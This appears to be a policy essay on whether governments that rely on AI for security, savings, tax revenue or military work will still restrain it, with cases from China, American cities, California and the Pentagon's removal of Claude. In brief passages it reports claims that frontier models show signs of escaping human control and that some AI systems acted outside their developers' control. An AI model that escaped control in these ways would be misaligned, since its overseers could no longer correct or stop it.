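China is a natural place to test whether reliance on security AI makes a government unwilling to restrain AI in general. If it does, China should be among the least willing. The contract data end in 2019, so they don't cover how much the police rely on AI now, but there is no sign that the state has given up the systems it bought.

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about losing control of AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

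jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports Sheehan's assessment and adds two cautions. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. Meanwhile the Chinese company Zhipu has said that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to what the essay warns about.

The essay's remedies also leave much room for AI. An extract in 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) calls for red lines and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also calls on governments to give industry space to experiment and to build AI into their own monitoring, safety testing and emergency response. A state that followed this advice would use more AI to control AI. 青原 lists risks including deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, but not police surveillance.

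On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. According to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods to ease the burden, and "sandboxes" for trying new products under lighter rules.

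Standards that cover a system's whole life could apply to training and so restrain frontier development, but for now they are only a plan. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still has no single national law on AI. The planning agency had already promised in July to speed up work on one, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On the same occasion, its spokesman praised Chinese companies for releasing trillion-parameter models. Officials repeated the promise three months later with no law published in between, so it is weak evidence that they are willing to restrain AI development.

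Wang also said that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international security incident and had done fairly well, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026). Wang concluded that countries should cooperate on safety standards. An official could as easily have used the same incident to argue that China needs stronger models for its own defence.

China's existing rules are more informative than the speeches. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exclude models that a company or agency develops and uses internally. Its facial recognition rules, which took effect in June 2025, forbid businesses from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would do. These rules also allow cameras in public places where public security requires them, and exempt research and algorithm training.

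So China does restrain AI, including a technology that its police use heavily. The restraints fall mainly on companies' products and on how businesses treat their customers. They largely spare the state's own security systems, as the argument about dependence predicts, and so far they have also spared frontier development. But competition with the United States for leadership in AI is an obvious explanation for the exemption for training, and it has nothing to do with the police. The warnings at least show that a government can use AI for security on a vast scale and still let its most authoritative journal describe the technology as a possible threat to human survival. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before American researchers' warnings drew attention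 in September.

### American cities that banned facial recognition

In the United States, unrest at first had the opposite effect. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and millions of people protested against the police. That June, Boston's council unanimously banned city use of facial recognition, citing its higher error rates on darker faces. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM stopped or paused selling it to police the same month. Protests against the police make surveillance harder to buy if the protesters can vote for the council that sets police rules.

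City bans had no effect on federal agencies. Six agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that they had used facial recognition on images from the protests.

Several of the local and state bans did not last long in their original form.

| Place | Police ban | What happened next | Reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | Ban kept, but voters loosened other surveillance rules in 2024 | Crime |
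| Boston | 2020 | Still in force in early 2025 | |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | Still in force in early 2025 | |
| Minneapolis | 2021 | Still in force in early 2025 | |
| New Orleans | 2020 | Council allowed searches for violent crimes in 2022 | Violent crime |
| Vermont | 2020 | Legislature added an exception in 2021 | Sexual exploitation of children |
| Virginia | 2021 | Legislature allowed listed uses in 2022 | Solving crimes |

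When officials loosened a ban, they cited crime rather than unrest. Murders in the United States had risen by nearly 30% in 2020, and New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates in the country when its council loosened its ban. This supports the first premise if a surge in murders counts as a crisis.

New Orleans's decision to let its police use facial recognition again does not support the claim that dependence makes governments unwilling to restrain AI. The police had officially been without the technology for a year and a half when the council allowed it again, so they can't have depended on it. They wanted it because they thought it would help. Most of the early bans were easy to pass because the police did not depend on the technology. Boston's police, for example, did not use it when the council banned it. The bans show that cities can restrain a tool before they rely on it, but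 very little about what they would do afterwards.

San Francisco did run into a small case of dependence, though on phones rather than facial recognition. Its ban was so broad that it covered the iPhones the city gave its staff, because they unlock by recognising a face. Within months the city amended the law to allow such devices where staff needed them and had no good alternative, as long as they left the face feature off.

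Police also cut back their use of facial recognition less than the formal bans suggest. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that the officers' own cities forbade. In New Orleans a private group ran a network of cameras that scanned faces in the street and sent alerts to officers' phones, although the city's 2022 rule allowed searches only for particular suspects. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before the *Post* revealed them.

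By then the crime wave that had justified the change had passed, with murders in New Orleans falling by more than half between 2022 and 2024. The council still did not restore the ban, and in 2025 it considered allowing live scanning as well. When officials relax a rule in an emergency, it may stay relaxed afterward, even if nobody depends on the tool. The European Union's AI Act includes exceptions for such emergencies. Since February 2025 it has forbidden police to scan faces live in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

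### Language models in police work

Police have since begun to use large language models, mostly for paperwork. In 2024 Axon, an American company that makes body cameras, introduced Draft One, which uses the audio from an officer's camera to draft a report for the officer to correct. In an experiment with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, it did not make report writing faster. Officers who use it could immediately go back to writing their own reports, so they do not depend on it, at least while they still know how to write them.

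Immigration enforcement agencies have a stronger reason to rely on such tools, because they can receive more text than their staff can read. The US Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems includes one from Palantir that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public. If tips multiply and the department hires nobody to read them, it could become dependent on the system in the same way as the hypothetical benefits agency. But the law doesn't require it to act on every tip, so it could leave some unread.

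A California law signed in October 2025 requires police to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to keep the first draft, so that a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. The state acted while the drafting tools were still new and police could easily have managed without them, and the law lets departments keep using them.

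## Budgets that count on AI growth

A finance ministry can rely on AI even if its staff don't use it. AI can cut a government's administrative costs, bring in tax from AI companies and their owners and employees, and speed up economic growth, which makes debt easier to manage. A government short of money has reason to hope for all three, but a restriction on AI would affect each differently.

### Savings, tax and growth

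The best-known savings figure comes from the British government's *State of Digital Government Review*, which estimated in January 2025 that fully digitising the public sector could bring gains of £45 billion a year. AI accounts for only part of that, since the estimate also covers simpler changes such as replacing paper forms with online ones. Because these are potential gains, a department that never achieves them has lost nothing it already had.

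The June 2025 spending review made the government more reliant on AI. The Treasury required departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 16% in real terms by 2029–30, and ministers expected AI to provide some of the savings. If AI saves less than expected, departments must find the money elsewhere. If they have also let staff go, an order to stop using AI would mean hiring people back.

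California is the clearest case of a government that relies on AI for tax revenue. In May 2026 the state legislature's budget adviser, the Legislative Analyst's Office, forecast that revenue over three financial years would be $25 billion higher than the governor had expected in January. Enthusiasm about AI and the resulting stock market boom had pushed up income tax receipts, which accounted for almost all the increase.

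The most quoted figure on growth comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and because companies imported much of the equipment, so it added less to American output than to investment. Furman also pointed out that without the investment boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

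A building boom also adds to growth only while spending is rising. If spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $600 billion, it adds as much as $200 billion to that year's output, but if it stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. For AI to keep growth high once spending levels off, businesses would have to produce more by using it.

AI shares then fell in the autumn of 2026. A slide in the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, raised the prospect of a broader economic downturn, according to LAist's *California budget analyst warns stock market crash poses risk of ballooning deficit* (2026). The fall did not directly affect what departments save by using AI, because their software works the same whatever the supplier's share price. AI companies might raise their prices later if investors stop covering their losses. It is too early to know how the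 fall will affect growth.

Tax revenue is the most exposed, but so far the fall has changed forecasts more than receipts. California's Legislative Analyst's Office wrote in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published on 18 November, that the AI boom "appears to be losing steam". Income tax collections had grown a little more slowly since the summer but were still above the budget's assumptions.

A ban on training stronger models would not affect most savings, just as it would cost the hypothetical benefits agency nothing at first, but it could reduce tax revenue within months. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future years, and many investors expect stronger models and large orders for the chips to train them. Nobody knows how far prices would fall. Some companies might gain if a ban let them spend less on training and profit from the models they already sell.

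### How growth affects debt

Economists usually measure a government's debt against gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The yearly change in that ratio is roughly:

change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × d + p

Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP. The primary deficit, p, is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP.

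As an illustration, suppose a country has debt at 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, and interest and growth rates of 4%. Interest and growth cancel out, so debt rises by 3 points in a year, to 103% of GDP. If growth were 5%, it would exceed the interest rate and lower the debt ratio by about 1 point, so debt would rise by only 2 points. The extra point of growth offsets about one point of deficit without spending cuts or tax rises.

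Over ten years, debt would reach 130% of GDP with the lower growth and about 119% with the higher. Each extra point of growth would help a country with debt at 50% of GDP only half as much. So the governments with the weakest finances have the most to gain from a technology that could raise growth.

The United States is close to the example. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP that year to 120% in 2036. It expected the economy to grow around 1.8% a year after inflation for most of that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has set a goal of 3% growth. If AI supplied the missing 1.2 points every year and nothing else changed, it would cancel about two thirds of the projected rise in debt. A treasury secretary who believed that would have a strong reason to oppose limits on frontier AI development.

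But other things probably would change. Companies building data centres borrow heavily, and people who expect to be richer save less, so an AI boom could raise interest rates. If interest rates rose by as much as the growth rate, the gain would gradually disappear as governments replaced old bonds with new ones at the higher rate. AI could also increase the primary deficit. Most rich countries collect far more tax from wages than from company profits, so growth that moved income from workers to companies could reduce tax revenue and leave more people claiming benefits.

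### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide whether to build factories and hire people, and officials can't order them to, but voters still blame officials when jobs disappear. Officials therefore have to offer companies reasons to invest, and they often avoid policies that might discourage investment, even before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

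Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the idea with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and only partly agreed. They found that a government could tax what shareholders take out of their companies, exempt what they reinvest, and redistribute a great deal without reducing investment. A steady tax of this kind takes the same share of a payout whether the shareholder takes it this year or in ten years, so it gives shareholders no reason to invest less. But if they expect the tax to start next year, they will take money out now, while it is untaxed, and investment will fall.

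On this account, markets limit governments mainly when policy is changing, and much less once it is settled. The same could be true of restraint on AI. Merely announcing a bill to limit AI training might lower share prices, and a government facing an election might drop the bill for that reason, even if the economy would have adjusted within a few years.

The main criticism of the theory of structural power is that governments do tax and regulate companies that could leave. The European Union regulates American technology companies that have threatened to withhold products from it. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American business lost one political fight after another from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, as Congress passed major laws on pollution, product safety and workplace safety. Business still had structural power in those years, so that power can't have been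 decisive.

Vogel also found that business tended to lose influence when the public thought the economy was strong and to regain it when people worried about growth. If that holds for AI, governments would be most reluctant to restrain the industry during the kind of economic crisis with which the argument about dependence begins. They would find it easier to be strict in good years, although they might also see less need.

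### States that live off AI

In Lindblom's account, officials serve business because they need it to employ voters. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict a worse situation, in which a state funded by AI no longer needs the voters. They argue that governments build schools, roads and fair courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax, and because citizens can threaten to remove them from power. If AI does most of the work, revenue comes from AI companies and the first reason disappears, because training a worker whom nobody will hire brings in no tax.

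Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and people still have to run the wells, the army and the ministries. AI could do those jobs. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse has begun when taxes on AI companies make up a share of government revenue similar to oil's share in Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022.

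Kulveit and colleagues make the broader argument that states need more than tax from people. States also need soldiers who will follow orders, officials who will apply the law, and a public that mostly pays its taxes and obeys the rules without being forced. Each group can refuse, but a government that automated its army, police and offices would no longer have to worry about refusal. Elections might continue but decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually, possibly alongside lower crime and better public services, so citizens might see little reason to object while they still could.

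Oil states are the best available test of these predictions, and the evidence is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that foreign companies used to keep.

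If Ross and Andersen are right, the harm depends on who collects the profits from AI. Most governments have no leading AI company to tax. If AI replaced their workers, they would lose wage taxes and gain little, leaving them poorer but still dependent on their citizens. The intelligence curse would mainly threaten the few countries where AI profits end up, above all the United States and China.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in places like Oman to rulers'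 fear of revolt. That explanation fits the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, because a ruler whose AI could stop any revolt would have less to fear.

A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine discuss both Norway and the Congo. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair for that pair, but it applies less to studies that follow the same countries before and after they find oil.

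The oil evidence therefore counts against the view that resource money always makes a state neglect its people. It can't be used to test the claim that a state might need no soldiers or officials, since no oil state has ever been able to do without them.

Neither claim is directly about restraint, since a state that no longer needed its citizens might still limit AI if its rulers thought AI could remove them as well. But oil offers some evidence about whether a government will restrain its source of revenue. Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991, takes 78% of oil companies' profits and has made electric cars so attractive that hardly anyone there buys a new petrol car. Yet it still offers companies new areas to explore for oil. It restrains its own people's use of oil but not the production that funds its budget. A government that taxed AI heavily and regulated its use but left frontier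 development alone would be doing much the same.

### California's reliance on technology income

No large government seems closer to relying on AI for revenue than California's. Little of the money comes from taxing AI companies directly, and the rest comes from people who own shares or receive them as pay. In January 2026 the state raised its forecast for personal income tax by $36.7 billion, after allowing for a change in tax rules, and its forecast for corporation tax by only $1.7 billion.

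Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares that become theirs in instalments. The state taxes each instalment as ordinary income at that day's price. Suppose an engineer receives 100 shares at $200 each and the state takes 10%, or $2,000. If the price halves before the next instalment of 100 shares, the state collects only $1,000, even though the engineer has the same job. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in December 2025 that stock pay at the state's technology companies brought in about $10 billion a year, roughly 10% of the income tax that employers withhold from pay.

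That would be only about 7% of all income tax, since withholding makes up about 70% of the total. Taxes on investors' gains add more. The State of California estimated that residents made $287 billion in taxable capital gains in 2025, equal to 8% of all personal income, a level reached in only three earlier periods in 30 years. Not all of those gains came from AI stocks, so exactly how much of the state's revenue depends on AI is unknown.

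A state analyst told CalMatters (2026) that the boost to income tax came from "a relatively small number of employees". This resembles the situation Drago and Laine fear, in which a treasury relies on a narrow group, but for now the people in that group have jobs and can vote.

Major stock market falls have cut income tax revenue by 30% for three years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *How Have Past Stock Market Downturns Affected Income Tax Revenue?* Based on the office's figures, a 30% loss would now cost very roughly $43 billion a year.

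The state's leaders knew about the risk and spent much of the money anyway. In January the governor's finance director said his department does not include recessions or market falls in its forecasts (CapRadio, *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom*, 2026). The budget Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June relied on AI revenue to delay large cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants. Yu's *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that if the market slows next year, the state will be $2 billion short by mid-2028 under Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, and the gap could then grow to $15 billion a year. If the market crashes in 2027, the annual gap could reach $35 billion, more than the state's reserves could cover.

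Closing even the $15 billion gap would require the state to undo almost every expansion of services since 2019 or introduce a tax larger than its present extra tax on top earners. Voters had just made that tax permanent through the ballot measure Proposition 3, and with it the state's reliance on top earners. California has kept a heavy tax on the people best able to leave, which counts against a strong version of the structural power theory.

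California has a financial interest in particular AI companies. *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*, by Sisney, quotes the state's May budget summary, which named possible stock market listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as events that could bring in more revenue than forecast. A listing lets employees sell shares they could not easily sell before, and the state taxes the gains. The summary did not count on any money from the listings, so losing them would not have caused a budget shortfall. Still, a limit on frontier AI development in California would apply to companies whose success could increase the state's tax revenue.

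### California as customer and regulator

California also buys from one of these companies. On 29 June 2026, the state announced an agreement that lets every state agency use Anthropic's Claude at half price, with free training and help from the company's developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Cities and counties get the same discount. The motor vehicles department already used Claude to shorten waiting times, the health care department used it for internal work on Medicaid, and two agencies used it to find and fix security flaws in the state's software.

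So far this looks more like use than dependence. The agencies pay per user and could stop renewing. Newsom said AI should not replace the human work of government, and the announcement gave no target for savings or job cuts. The discount could still create supplier dependence if agencies build their routines around Claude and the price later rises. The network security work is the most likely to create technology dependence. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* notes that the state expanded its use of Claude after the federal government labelled Anthropic a possible supply chain risk.

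California's decisions on AI bills became stricter as its revenue and discounts grew, which is the opposite of what would be expected if these had made the state reluctant to regulate AI.

| Year | Bill | Outcome | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Vetoed | Safety plans for the largest models before training, and the ability to shut them down |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Signed | Frontier developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
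| 2025 | SB 7 | Vetoed | Human oversight when employers use software to discipline or dismiss people |
| 2026 | SB 947 | Signed | Employers may not rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss people |
| 2026 | SB 1119 | Signed | Protections and safety audits for children's use of companion chatbots |
| 2026 | AB 1405 and SB 813 | Enacted | A state framework for independent audits of AI |

The bill on dismissals that Newsom signed in 2026 resembles the one he vetoed a year earlier. The state's chamber of commerce opposed it because it found the definitions too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists other laws he signed the same day. Under these laws, employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and companies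 that make genetic material to order must check who their customers are.

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their developers' control, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in SB 1047, which he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also sought independent safety audits, and Newsom called for stricter federal regulation (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). Five days later, he named experts to carry out the order (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

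The new laws are real evidence against the claim that a government that profits from AI won't regulate it. They are much weaker evidence that such a government would restrain frontier development, because they cost AI companies little. A rule on dismissals applies to employers, and an audit does not stop a company from training its next model. Even a kill switch costs a developer very little until somebody uses it. California has never passed a law that would noticeably reduce the value of the shares it taxes.

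SB 1047 came closest to restraining frontier development, and Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, as Lindblom might have predicted. But he said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and might give the public false confidence while smaller ones did harm. The veto came before the Anthropic agreement and most of the present windfall, so neither can explain it.

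California might also lose less from a limit on training than its leaders fear. It collects income tax from engineers who live there, but companies can train models in data centres elsewhere. A California law that drove training to Texas might leave the engineers, and their taxes, in San Francisco. A national or international limit would hurt California's budget more, because companies could not avoid it by moving the work, and share prices would probably fall more.

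### Saving the windfall

A government that saves a windfall can avoid cutting services when the windfall ends. The Legislative Analyst's Office advises California to put any revenue above its forecast into reserves or debt repayment. It also set that forecast below recent trends so that the state would not promise services it could afford only in a boom. In May, the office noted that the governor's January budget drew $10 billion from reserves and borrowed almost $6 billion more while revenue was surging.

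California can't save all of an unexpected gain because its constitution requires it to spend about 50 cents of each extra dollar, mostly on schools and community colleges. The $25 billion improvement in May therefore left about $12 billion for the legislature to save or spend. Teachers hired with the rest will expect to keep their jobs after the boom ends.

Norway has a stricter rule for oil. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund and, over time, spends only the fund's expected real return, now about 3% of its value a year. If oil revenue stopped, the government would still have the fund. A state that treated AI revenue this way could restrict the industry and lose future deposits without having to cut public services. It would have to start during a boom, though, when groups that want public funding would press it to spend the money.

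A government can also rely less on expected savings by cutting a department's budget only after an AI system has demonstrably reduced costs. Waiting delays the benefit, and ministers facing a deficit may feel they can't wait. Any staff cuts that followed would also still reduce fallback capacity.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Some people who worry that AI will make a few investors very rich want governments to own shares, so that the public gets part of the profits. Several governments already do. Singapore's and Qatar's state investment funds took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

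Owning a stake in an AI company gives a government a direct financial reason to regulate it leniently. If a government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a proposed limit on training would cut the company's value by 30%, passing the limit would cost the government $30 billion on paper. Because the government would be the company's part-owner as well as its regulator, rivals would also have good reason to doubt that it treated all companies alike.

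Taxing profits creates a similar conflict, because the government loses revenue when profits fall. Governments have restricted tobacco despite the revenue they earn from it. But tax revenue falls gradually and official forecasts can make the cause less clear, whereas a stake in a listed company can lose value on the day a minister announces a bill. A stake could also help a regulator if it came with a board seat and early knowledge of what the company was building. Non-voting shares would create the same conflict without providing that access.

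Norway's fund avoids part of the problem because it is allowed to invest only abroad. Other governments regulate most of the companies it invests in, so Norwegian ministers seldom have to choose between regulating a company and protecting the fund's shares. The United States can't easily copy this for AI, because most of the leading companies are American. It could instead have an independent manager with no say in regulation control the shares, or spread the money over the whole stock market so that losses at AI companies would matter less.

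Paying the profits directly to citizens would give more people a reason to resist restraint. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who reduce it risk losing their seats. With a national AI dividend, every household could see what a limit on frontier development might cost it. Citizens might then vote against the limit, which is a different problem from the one Drago and Laine worry about, where governments no longer need their citizens.

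## What it cost the Pentagon to stop using one company's AI

The US military has given up an AI system that its staff used every day, whereas California can only forecast what it would lose if a limit on AI hurt its technology companies. Between February and October 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) removed Anthropic's language model Claude from its classified networks. Officials, reporters and courts recorded much of what this involved, so the expense and disruption that people predicted can be compared with what happened.

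### How Claude became embedded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, through other companies' software. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to expand the use of AI across the department.

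Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps the military aim weapons, was one of the programs that used Claude. Air Force Times reports that Claude was the first AI model the military approved for classified networks. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, explains that Claude had no competitor there until Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Google's and OpenAI's models still worked only in unclassified settings. The department therefore depended heavily on Anthropic for classified work and much less for other work.

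In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own.

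The Pentagon replied that no supplier should have a veto over military decisions. It also said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. So the two sides were arguing mostly about who had the right to set limits. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

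Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms or be designated a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without limits. The department was evidently reluctant to lose Claude, since it considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying it.

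### The order and the designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Defense Department and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. The exception is some evidence that the department depended on the technology, because it needed more time even though it was the agency in a dispute with the company.

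The war with Iran began the next day. According to press reports, Claude was used in the first strikes, but the evidence of its use in the following weeks is firmer. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

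News accounts give different dates for the designation. Hegseth announced it on social media on 27 February but made the formal legal determination on 3 March, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department notified Anthropic on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports the department's public statement of 5 March.

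On 27 August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a different law, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in November that the court would agree to.

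### The costs reported in March

The fullest list of difficulties comes from Reuters interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, published in Air Force Times. The military has to certify software before using it on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Programmers had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write prompts and workflows (chains of automated tasks) for Maven. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose the AI agents they had built on Claude to sift large amounts of data, and those who wrote software with Claude Code lost that tool as well.

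Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. An office that can do this has some fallback capacity, so it may not have depended on Claude.

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. She would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, CBS News reported. One expert expected "a flurry of waiver requests", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The number of exemptions she granted would be a better measure of the Pentagon's dependence than the date it finished removing Claude.

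Before contractors could remove Claude, they had to find out where they were using it. Software companies build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought sends some of its work to Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) points out that even producing an accurate list could be hard. A government can't estimate the cost of dropping a model without knowing where it uses it.

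Some people also put off the work. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle within the six-month phase-out. Others at the Pentagon were still using Claude to build new workflows. Waiting made some sense, because an office that needed two months to rebuild its workflows could wait four months before starting and avoid the work if a settlement came. A settlement also seemed possible, because the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the order and told the company that they were "very close".

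The delay therefore reflects both the technical difficulty of leaving and the hope of not having to, and the two are hard to separate. The March accounts may also overstate the difficulty, because many of the people interviewed were anonymous users who liked Claude and resented the order, and because contractors can earn money from recertification.

### How long it took

The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense found from the department's memos.

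| Date of order | Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies's first memo | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies's second memo | 29 September |

Davies's two memos are nearly identical, but in the second he no longer calls Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. Passing the order down then took up much of the available time. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which is less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory formally notified contractors that they had to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that learned of the deadline from that notice had less than eight weeks to remove the products.

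On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the move was complete. He was talking about classified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), but he did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), from the Korean news site 아이뉴스24. The BBC's report came 220 days after the president's order, 39 days after the first deadline and six days after the last.

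Accounts differ on when Maven switched. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that on 8 June the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements for Claude across its classified systems. According to 아이뉴스24, the BBC's sources said the switch finished late because many systems used Claude. The Korean article names Maven as one of those systems but doesn't say when it switched. All three accounts could be true if Maven changed models in June or July and less prominent systems took longer. If Maven was among the last to change, Michael's account was too optimistic.

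The whole move took a little over seven months, less than the 12 to 18 Saunders had estimated. Part of the reason may be that he was describing replacing an entire system, whereas Palantir could keep Maven and change the model inside it. Officials under a presidential deadline may also have approved replacements faster than usual. If they did so by testing less, some of the burden of switching remains and could still appear as errors.

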